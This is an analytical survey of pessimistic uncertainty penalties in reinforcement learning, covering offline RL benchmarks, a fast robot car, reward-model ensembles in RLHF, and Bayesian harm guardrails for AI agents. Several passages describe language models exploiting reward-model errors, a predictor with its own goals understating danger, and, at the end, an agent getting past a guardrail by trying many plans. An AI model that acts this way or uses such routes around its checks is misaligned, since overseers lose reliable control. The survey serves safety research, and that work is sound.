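The same multiplier can mean very different amounts of caution, depending on whether the penalty applies to each step or to the total. Many methods simulate the future with learned models of the environment and penalise the reward at every simulated step. Suppose each reward estimate has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and rewards count 1% less with each step into the future. Subtracting $\sigma$ at every step lowers the total value by $100\sigma$. If the errors at different steps are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only about $7\sigma$, so a multiplier of 1 per step amounts to a multiplier of about 14 on the total. If the same error affects every step, the standard deviation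 of the total is $100\sigma$, so the multiplier on the total is also 1.

Luis and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the variance of the total value across models and subtracting a multiple of its square root, the standard deviation. In their 2023 tests on D4RL, a benchmark of fixed datasets from simulated robots, the method averaged 70.4 over 12 datasets, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. Also taking the minimum of two critics gave 70.2, so the standard-deviation penalty worked about as well by itself. The best method in their comparison scored 79.3.

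In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether the penalty is needed. They begin with a game with two arms, the first of which pays 1 with probability 0.5. The log contains only plays of the first arm, and the predictions of an ensemble trained on it differ about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. With a large enough penalty, the player chooses the first arm for all 100 turns of the real game, even if the second is much better. A player with no penalty, trained to do well on average across the ensemble, tries the second arm briefly and then commits to whichever seems better. Compared with the penalized player, it does slightly worse if the second arm is bad and much better if it is good.

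If every payout rate for the second arm were equally likely, a player who knew the rate would average 0.625 per turn, while one who always played the first arm would average 0.5. As with upper confidence bounds, exploring makes sense here only because a player loses little on a bad turn.

Ni and colleagues then built a full learning system on this principle, with 100 models of the environment, and measured the effect of adding a penalty. With a multiplier of 1, the penalty subtracts 1 from a simulated reward when the models disagree by the average amount for that dataset. The table gives average scores on the same kind of scale as before.

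| Benchmark | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze navigation (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

In the first row, raising the multiplier from 0.04 to 0.2 hardly changes the score, but another fivefold increase, to 1, lowers it by about seven points. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty ruins the result. The effect also varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On one dataset from a one-legged hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, while heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets.

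This comparison favours the system without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned its other settings with the penalty at zero and kept them when they added one. Even without a penalty, the system stops a simulation once its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. Simulations often run for hundreds of steps before stopping, and their length partly substitutes for the penalty. With rewards discounted by 1% per step, the critic's estimate of rewards after the simulation has 95% of its full weight after five steps but only 5% after 300, so an inflated estimate does less damage in a long simulation. When the stopping rule ended simulations much earlier, the first row's average fell from 80.1 to 22.5, with severe overestimation of values.

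Cautious methods also remain ahead on average. The best of them scored 83.6 on the first benchmark, and 64.9 against 28.8 on the full set of six mazes. The penalty on disagreement had failed on those mazes, but this result shows that another form of caution can work there. Ni and colleagues found that their system did best where the data were poor or moderately varied, and worst where the data came from decent but narrow behaviour. It was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

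Other recent papers disagree about how hard the multiplier is to set. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a lower confidence bound and reports good results over a wide range of multipliers, with worse results only at the extremes. Its gains level off after a modest number of critics. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that penalties need careful tuning and can later prevent useful exploration. It trains a range of policies, from cautious to bold, and chooses among them in each state once the system can act. It uses MOPO's measure of uncertainty, which mostly reflects noise in the environment rather than disagreement between models.

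The scores also depend on trials in the true environment, which an engineer with only a fixed log can't run. Ni and colleagues follow common practice in choosing some settings by how well the finished policy performs there. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that papers often leave such trials unreported, and it credits Kurenkov and Kolesnikov with showing how an algorithm's measured performance changes with the number of trials. A method that works at only one multiplier in ten may score very well on a benchmark and still be a poor choice for someone who gets one attempt.

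### Fast driving with fewer crashes

Mistakes are more serious for a robot that learns in the real world, since it can break itself. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) taught a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over rough ground. The car's fastest driving is close to the speed at which it rolls over, so it has to take some risk to go fast, but it will crash repeatedly while learning if it ignores that risk.

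Each critic in RACER's ensemble predicts a distribution of future reward. The system averages these distributions into one and trains the car to maximise the average reward in the worst cases, which is CVaR with the sign reversed. It starts with a low speed limit and raises it only as the critics become confident. Another training term increases the estimated uncertainty of actions beyond the limit.

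In simulation, Stachowicz and Levine ran each method five times for 250,000 steps and counted rollovers.

| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Speed (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method (soft actor-critic) | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| Separate critic that predicts safety | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| CVaR with a normal distribution | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
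| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without the speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |

RACER's car rolled over about a quarter as often as the standard one and was still faster in the end. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that a critic trained on fewer crashes wastes less of its capacity on them. The epistemic part accounts for much of the improvement, since removing it raises the number of rollovers by 65% to 77%. The version with a normal distribution trained unstably, and such a distribution also poorly describes a reward that is usually high but occasionally very low.

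The confidence level matters here too. At about 90%, the car was safer and faster than one that maximised the average, but at 95% and above its performance dropped sharply. On the real car, RACER failed twice during training, neither time at more than 2 metres per second. The standard method failed four times, twice above that speed. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they are consistent with the simulations.

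In one simulated rollover, the CVaR fell as soon as a single critic in RACER's ensemble predicted the crash, even though the average prediction stayed high. RACER averages the critics' distributions before it applies CVaR, so one critic's prediction of a crash lowers the CVaR by adding the crash to the tail of the averaged distribution. RACER doesn't penalise the disagreement itself, and it would respond in the same way if every critic gave the crash that average probability.

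The earlier *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) did apply CVaR to disagreement alone. It calculated the average reward under each model and optimised for the worst share of models. On an option-pricing problem, the result was overly cautious. A version based on exponential utility was also overly cautious at its mildest setting, but behaved almost like the risk-neutral method at settings ten and a hundred times stronger. Stronger risk aversion should have produced more caution, so noisy training may explain these results as much as the risk measures do.

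A penalty can also fail by applying caution everywhere. Some systems train a critic to predict the cost of unsafe behaviour, then raise all its predictions as a precaution. If every action looks dangerous, the predictions don't show how to make the policy safer. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) raises predictions mainly where the critic is uncertain, and by more where the predicted cost is above average. On one task, this cut the error in the direction the critic gives the policy from 0.58 with an ordinary safety critic to 0.10, while raising all predictions increased it to 1.95.

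The effect on behaviour was smaller. The reported cut of about 40% in safety violations is relative to a system with no safety critic. On the button-pressing task behind that figure, the new method scored 6.0 for safety violations, no better than an ordinary safety critic (6.0) or a uniformly cautious one (5.6), and all three scores vary by more than 2 either way. It earned a higher reward, 6.4 compared with 5.1 and 5.5 respectively, so its advantage on this task was that it avoided unnecessary caution, not that it was safer.

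### How a language model exploits its reward model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

The reward model is only an approximation of what people want. It may have learned, for example, that longer answers are better, because the longer answers in its training data usually were. Training a language model against it then rewards padding. The language model doesn't need to understand the flaw, because training makes high-scoring answers more frequent.

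This pressure can be strong. Ideal training multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. With $\beta = 0.2$, a response scored one point too high becomes about 148 times as likely, relative to an equally good one with the right score. Lowering $\beta$ lets the language model learn more from the reward model but also makes it exploit the reward model's errors more. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 by treating a stronger reward model as the truth. As training continued, the weaker model's score diverged from the "true" score.

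This resembles the robot's problem with untried actions, and researchers have tried the same remedy. In 2023 Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the average minus a multiple of the variance, and the minimum. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), the two cautious rules reduced exploitation of the reward models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, reached similar conclusions but found that the minimum can do worse than the average if the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

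Suppose ten reward models score two responses, one sound and one suspect. All ten give the sound response 1 point. Eight give the suspect response 2 points, and the other two give it −1.

| Rule | Sound response | Suspect response |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1.40 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1 | 0.68 |
| Average of the five lowest scores (CVaR) | 1 | 0.80 |
| Entropic risk with $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 0.43 |
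| Minimum | 1 | −1 |

Only the plain average prefers the suspect response. Hahami and colleagues show that all three of Coste's rules are related to entropic risk, which for rewards is

$$-\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

The entropic risk measure of the reward models' scores approaches their average when $\beta$ is large and their minimum when $\beta$ is small. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the variance rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, with a multiplier of $1/(2\beta)$. Choosing between the average, the minimum and the variance rule then means deciding how far the reward models' probabilities might be wrong.

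The variance rule can overshoot, as it did for estimates of harm. With a multiplier above about 1.7, the suspect response in the table scores below −1, lower than any of the ten models scores it. Entropic risk never falls below the lowest model's score. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because finer details of a distribution are hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71% with five reward models, and reducing that to 10% would take about 200 models.

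Their formula uses $\beta$, which is already part of the training, to set both how far the language model may stray and how far to distrust the reward models. They acknowledge that the two values needn't be equal, so someone still has to choose the multiplier. The paper also derives the opposite rule, in which disagreement raises the score, from a Bayesian calculation that doesn't consider robustness. The minus sign in the penalty comes from wanting to guard against exploitation. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule produces better language models.

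### What newer language-model studies test

Several recent methods use the same vocabulary but address different problems. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) subtracts a penalty for variance between different goals, such as accuracy and formatting. The penalty stops a model from making up for a serious failure on one goal with a high score on another. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the largest model trained with RVPO scored 0.254, compared with 0.207 for a rival method, averaged over five training runs. The gain is useful, but it doesn't show whether penalizing uncertainty about a single reward works.

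CVaR has entered language-model training in a similar way. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one existing reward model and trains to improve the worst-scoring share of outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach as optimising the average over the worst fraction of responses. The approach can make very bad answers rarer if the reward model gives them low scores. If the model scores a bad answer too highly, the answer falls outside the tail and the method misses it. Correcting this would require a tail over reward models, as in the third row of the table above. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for heavy-tailed reward distributions but don't test it.

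*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to the original problem. Its method reduces a reward when members of the ensemble or human raters disagree, and the paper reports 93.6% fewer cases of exploitation. The result comes from small grid worlds, where a system moves between squares, and may not carry over to language.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution can make results worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model at three levels of conservatism, meaning how closely it had to stay to its original behaviour. They then trained each version further against three small reward models, with correct answers to maths problems as the true goal. Their measure of damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as conservatism increased.

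The evidence for this is weak. With three conditions, the results would fall in that order one time in six by chance, so the claimed statistical significance can't be right. The proposed explanation is that conservative training makes responses less varied, but the measured variety before the second stage was nearly identical in all three versions. The measure of damage also counts only cases where the reward models' score exceeded the true one, and the true score was mostly higher. In any case, the study varies closeness to the original behaviour and doesn't test a penalty on disagreement.

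Computation is another obstacle, because every extra reward model has to score every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that reduce this computation by having the ensemble members share most of their parameters, but sharing also makes the members more likely to make the same errors. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a single reward model and penalises responses whose internal features are unlike those of ordinary responses.

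### Ten models with the same error

Suppose each of the ten models from the running example gives a new action, D, a 0.01 probability of harm. The true probability is 0.20, perhaps because the training data left out the conditions in which D is dangerous.

| Measure | Action B | Action D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean plus ten standard deviations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
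| CVaR at 99% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 20$ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Worst case | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| True probability | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Every rule chooses D, whatever the multiplier or confidence level. In 1,000 uses, D would cause about 200 harms instead of the expected 10.

No measure of spread can detect an error that all the models share, even if the models disagree, because adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change the distances between them. If all ten estimates for action A were too low by 0.10, the correct values would be 0.11 nine times and 0.21 once, but the standard deviation would still be 0.03.

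In practice, the models share only part of their error. Suppose the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.02 across similar actions and each model's own part has one of 0.01. The ten models will then differ by about 0.01, while their average is typically wrong by about 0.02. Adding models averages away only the unshared error, which is the part visible as disagreement. With 1,000 models, the average is still typically wrong by about 0.02, and the spread is still about 0.01.

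This limits how far results like the one in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) apply. The paper proves that if reward models are independent approximations of a perfect reward, training against their average approaches the result of training against the perfect reward, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. But an average of independent draws converges to the mean of their distribution. If raters tend to prefer long answers, every reward model trained on their ratings may overvalue length, and averaging more of them won't remove that bias.

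Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared failures in ensembles of reward models. Training each member on a different resampling of the same comparisons doesn't remove a bias that runs through all the comparisons. Members that differ in data, raters or design are more likely to disagree on the inputs where errors matter. RACER's car benefited from an ensemble because one critic happened to predict the rollover. If none had, the CVaR would have reflected the danger no better than the average.

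### Disagreement when conditions change

Even without shared errors, the size of the disagreement may not match the size of the mistakes. If the disagreement is three times too small everywhere, tripling the penalty's multiplier fixes the problem. Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuned multipliers in language-model training may be making this kind of correction. But if the disagreement is about right for familiar cases and three times too small for unfamiliar ones, no single multiplier suits both, and the penalty falls furthest short in the unfamiliar cases, where it is most needed.

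Training a language model against reward models moves it towards responses unlike those that people compared, but the reward models still have to score them. The usual way of training reward models also makes them overconfident. It records only which response won, so a winner that 51% of people would prefer counts the same as one that 99% would prefer. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping the strength of each preference and training with a penalty that is lowest when the predicted probabilities are accurate.

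Some evidence does support using ensemble disagreement. Ni and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as showing that it stays reliable when the data shift. In their own two-armed game, disagreement also rises tenfold where the log has no data. That increase is harder to interpret than it looks, though, because Young proved that ensemble disagreement can depend on how the engineer initialises the networks. The same penalty multiplier could therefore produce a different amount of caution under a different initialisation.

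Observing outcomes can reveal model errors that the spread doesn't show. If an engineer tried action D 20 times, there would be a 79% chance of at least three harms, compared with 0.1% if the models were right. The test would expose the error quickly but cause about four harms. In language-model training, people can rate a sample of the highest-scoring responses at little risk. A robot's engineer can run some trials in simulation or at low speed, though the results depend on how closely those conditions match the real ones.

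## Can a cautious harm estimate serve as a safeguard for an AI agent?

The methods in the previous section build caution into the system that makes the decisions. Another option is to leave that system unchanged and check each action it proposes with a separate predictor, which estimates the probability that the action will cause harm. A guardrail refuses the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the guardrail would allow action A if the estimate were the posterior mean of 0.02, but refuse it if the estimate were the dissenting model's 0.11.

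### The most worrying plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a harm estimate with a guarantee. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee's average estimate of harm may be too low if the right member is in the minority, whereas the highest estimate can't be too low. In practice, some theories are much more plausible than others, and a long enough list will include an absurd one that predicts disaster whatever the agent does. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for which theories to count.

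The first rule multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory. The guardrail then uses the harm probability from the theory with the largest product. For action A, the nine models that agree can be treated as one theory with a posterior probability of 0.9. Its product is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the remaining model's is 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.011. The rule picks the remaining model, so the harm estimate is 0.11.

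Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories form a countable list with no duplicates, and that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior weight. Under these conditions the true theory eventually has more posterior weight than any other. Write $p$ for a theory's weight, $h$ for its harm probability, $\tau^*$ for the true theory and $\tilde\tau$ for the one the rule picks. Then

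$$p(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \ge p(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \ge p(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

The first inequality holds because the true theory has the most weight, and the second because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $p(\tau^*)$ gives the result.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and its proof works only once the true theory is the leading one. By then, a guardrail that simply used the leading theory would have the exact probability of harm. The rule's caution is useful mainly before that point, when the theorem guarantees nothing, which is the situation if the dissenting theory is right about A.

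In that early period the rule can also violate monotonicity. Suppose the majority theory gives 0.02 for a riskier version of A, instead of 0.01. The products are now 0.018 for the majority theory and 0.011 for the dissenting one, so the rule picks the majority theory and the estimate falls from 0.11 to 0.02. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would block A but allow the riskier version. Splitting a theory into variants can also change the estimate. If two variants of the dissenting theory shared its weight equally, each would have a product of 0.0055, so the rule would pick the majority theory and A's estimate would be 0.01.

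### A bound for changing data

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on its earlier actions and the world may change. The true theory might then never have the largest posterior weight. But Bengio and colleagues show that, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the true theory's posterior weight never drops below $\delta$ times its prior weight. For example, with a prior weight of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the posterior weight has at least a 95% chance of never dropping below 0.005.

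The proof uses one divided by the true theory's posterior weight. If the data come from the true theory, this quantity doesn't increase on average, like the price of a stock with no expected profit. The chance that such a price ever reaches twenty times its starting value is at most one in twenty, since otherwise an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling if the price got that high.

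The second rule uses this fact. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and includes each theory whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest harm probability among the included theories. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is at least the true harm probability for every action at every time.

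For action A, the majority theory ranks first and is always included. The dissenting theory has 0.1 of the combined weight of 1, so it is included only if $\alpha$ is at most 0.1. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 gives little protection. If the true theory had a prior weight of 0.5, the guarantee would hold with a probability of just under 80%, and if its prior weight was 0.1, there would be no guarantee. To get 95% in the second case, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. Nobody knows the true theory's prior weight, so choosing $\alpha$ means guessing how low that weight might be.

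Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound for changing data, equal to the largest product from the first rule divided by $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight. With a prior weight of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for A is 0.011/0.005 = 2.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

The table shows how the estimates for A change with the dissenter's posterior weight.

| Dissenter's weight | Mean plus one standard deviation | First rule | Second rule, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
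|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.070 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.09 | 0.048 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.08 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the weight falls from 0.10 to 0.09, the mean plus one standard deviation drops by about 5%, while the second rule's estimate drops by a factor of eleven. Under the second rule, a small error in the posterior can therefore reverse the guardrail's decision. But the mean plus one standard deviation can leave the user underprotected. If the dissenter is right, the true probability is 0.11, and reaching it takes three standard deviations at a weight of 0.10 and about ten at a weight of 0.01. The second rule reaches 0.11 at any weight, provided that $\alpha$ is low enough to include the dissenter.

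Both guarantees depend on the true theory having some prior weight. For action D in the previous section, all ten models gave 0.01 when the true value was 0.20, so both rules would also give 0.01. More data may not help. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Bengio and colleagues show that in such a case the posterior swings back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each theory in turn.

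### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features earn rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every reward. It favours arms with high expected rewards but sometimes tries others.

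The game explodes and ends if a reward exceeds a fixed level, set at about the expected average reward of the best arm. The arms with the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. Each episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail refuses every arm. The test ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared the two rules with a guardrail that uses the posterior mean probability of harm and one that uses the true probability, which would normally be unknown.

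The second rule traded reward against deaths, as expected. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but got little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked very little and the agent often died. Raising $\alpha$ increased reward up to a point, but with a threshold of 0.1, deaths eventually became so frequent that reward fell too. For middling values of $\alpha$, the rule did about as well as the posterior mean, with less reward and more deaths in some settings and the opposite in others. The first rule was about as conservative as the second with a low $\alpha$, even though the data weren't independent.

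The posterior mean's good performance is unsurprising because the game draws the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior. The posterior mean is therefore right on average, and the more cautious rules have little to correct. They might have more of an advantage if the prior were badly wrong, but the experiment didn't test this, or what happens when the true list isn't among the candidates.

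The theoretical guarantee is also hard to use, even in this small game. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The mid-range values that worked reasonably well are probably far above that. In a separate run without a guardrail, the second rule's estimates at large $\alpha$ were high enough much more often than the theory guarantees, but this was due to the less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimates were usually too low.

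The threshold has to be chosen carefully because risk accumulates over successive actions. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent often died even under the cheating guardrail. If every step carries a 10% risk, the chance of dying within 25 steps is 93%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a threshold of about 0.002 per step.

### Cantelli's inequality during exploration

A guardrail can also use the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) does this for an agent that must stay safe while it learns. The agent counts where each action has taken it and uses the counts to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps. It also estimates the standard deviation of that probability, which tends to be larger when the agent has seen less. Each action's score is the mean risk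 plus the number of standard deviations that Cantelli's inequality requires for a chosen confidence, such as three for 90%.

The agent may take any action whose score is within a set limit. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest mean risk, since a robot in a dangerous place must still act. The confidence it requires falls each time it revisits a state, so eventually only the mean determines which actions are allowed. The mean and standard deviation are approximations, so the stated confidence is approximate too.

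In one test, the agent had to cross a narrow bridge on a grid of 400 squares, where 4% of its moves slipped in a random direction. It could see unsafe squares up to two steps away. Mitta and colleagues varied the risk limit and the agent's initial belief about slipping. The table gives averages over ten agents. A failure means entering an unsafe square.

| Starting belief | Risk limit | Crossings | Failures | Episodes |
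|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.33 | 404 | 54 | 500 |
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 506 | 418 | 1,500 |
| Weakly informative | 0.33 | 424 | 32 | 500 |
| Weakly informative | 0.01 | 385 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 407 | 14 | 500 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 421 | 1 | 500 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty | none | 415 | 991 | 1,500 |

The safeguard greatly reduced failures, and in most settings the agent also learned faster because fewer episodes ended early. But for the agent with the uninformative belief, tightening the limit from 0.33 to 0.01 raised the failure rate from 11% to 28%. This agent initially considered every outcome of a move equally likely, so whenever it saw an unsafe square, no action met the strict limit and it picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then looked safest, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. One agent kept choosing to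 stay on one square until it slipped off.

The accurate belief led to more failures than the weakly informative one at the same limit, 14 compared with 0.5. The weakly informative agent was safer partly because it overestimated the chance of slipping in any particular direction, at about 6% instead of 1%, and so kept further from the edge. When Mitta and colleagues let the agent move diagonally as well, the same belief and limit produced only 18 crossings and 15 failures in 500 episodes.

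### Asking a mentor

An agent that avoids everything uncertain needs another way to learn. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give it a mentor, which can be a person or an existing policy known to be safe. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a share $\beta$ of the total. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these models.

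With $\beta = 0.85$, the majority theory about action A covers enough probability on its own, so the worst case is 0.01 and the agent prefers A to B. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent must also keep the dissenting theory, and it prefers B. The preference jumps as it does under the second rule, but here the jump depends on how much probability the more plausible models already cover.

At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor's behaviour from its posteriors, and calculates how well the mentor would do if both were right. If the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor for help falls towards zero.

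The safety result is that designers can set $\beta$ so that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never causes a given event for the first time. The event must belong to a class of limited complexity that the designers choose in advance, but they don't need to know how to describe it formally. This is an attractive way to handle failures nobody has thought of. But it gives no protection against a harm that has already happened once, and the same caution can keep the agent from causing beneficial events that have never happened before.

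The agent's safety comes from its pessimism, and the mentor's role is to show it other actions that work, rather than to veto its actions as a supervisor could. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a complicated plan that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble into such a plan alone.

The results assume that the true model of the world and the mentor's true policy are among the candidates. This assumption is mild because the candidates can include every model that a computer could in principle represent. But calculating the posterior over so many models is infeasible, so engineers could at best approximate the agent.

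### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A guardrail is only as trustworthy as its predictor. A powerful predictor that acquired its own goals in training might understate the danger of actions that served them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a predictor that has no such goals. The training data distinguish established facts from claims people have made, so that the predictor learns to judge whether a claim is true instead of imitating the people who make it. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

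The guardrail compares the predicted probabilities of harm from acting and from abstaining, and refuses if acting increases the log-odds of harm too much. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. An action that raises the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the log-odds by 0.70, while one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.51 increases them by only 0.04. A rise from one in a million to two in a million increases them by 0.69. A fixed limit on the increase can therefore block an action that doubles a tiny risk but allow one that adds a percentage point to a large risk.

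This guardrail uses the posterior probability of harm. For a single use of action A, that is the mean, 0.02, which does not account for how much the theories disagree. Any extra caution has to come from the limit, which Bengio and colleagues suggest setting low enough to allow for errors in the estimate. The 2026 proposal therefore drops the search for the most worrying plausible theory, which was central to the 2024 paper.

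Its main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose guardrail would let through too much harm. The theorem groups predictors by how well they do on the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most $C \times R$.

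The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether $R$ and $C$ are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. Their example is a chatbot that damages the mental health of 100 users by sending each of them 100 harmful replies, where the guardrail must wrongly approve all 10,000. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all of them occurring would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They argue that $C$ is small because training does not directly favour predictors that cause harm.

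The chatbot example treats errors as independent, which the theorem doesn't assume, and this makes the danger look more remote than it may be. One misunderstanding about how vulnerable people react could produce most of the 10,000 errors at once, just as one gap in the training data can mislead a whole ensemble. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by honest mistakes from the theorem's scope, and they acknowledge that nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

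The case for the guardrail also assumes that it would be adequate if the predictor were perfect. It might not be, because actions that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. If 100 approved actions each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05 and the increases added up, the probability of disaster would go from 1% to about 60%. The comparison with abstaining also assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice, which may be false for a system that controls a moving car or advises a doctor.

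### When plausible theories block every new action

Excessive caution can last forever. Suppose a theory makes the same predictions as the true one about everything the agent has done so far, but predicts disaster whenever the agent tries something new. Only a new action could produce evidence against this theory, and the guardrail prevents new actions. If the theory starts out a tenth as plausible as the true one, it remains a tenth as plausible however much data the agent collects. With an inclusion level of 0.05, the second rule would refuse every new action indefinitely.

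Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper lists this as an open problem and suggests a mentor as a possible solution. A mentor who safely does something new provides evidence the agent couldn't get alone. This works only for actions a mentor can perform and is willing to try, which may exclude many tasks people would most want a more capable agent to do.

Errors in the posterior can make the guardrail too cautious or not cautious enough. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect engineers to train neural networks to estimate posteriors, because exact ones can't feasibly be computed for realistic theories. Besides a good average, the paper's second rule requires finding the theory above the cutoff that gives the highest probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set of theories above the cutoff is much harder than approximating the posterior. If the search misses the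 dissenting theory, the estimate for action A is 0.01 and nothing in the output reveals the mistake.

### An agent that finds the estimator's errors

An agent can also defeat a guardrail by proposing plans until one passes. Suppose the guardrail rejects any plan whose estimated harm probability is above 0.05, and every plan that would achieve the agent's goal has a true harm probability of 0.10. The estimates have random errors that are roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single plan has only a 0.6% chance of passing, but if the agent tries 1,000 plans with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 99.8%. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it can happen even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

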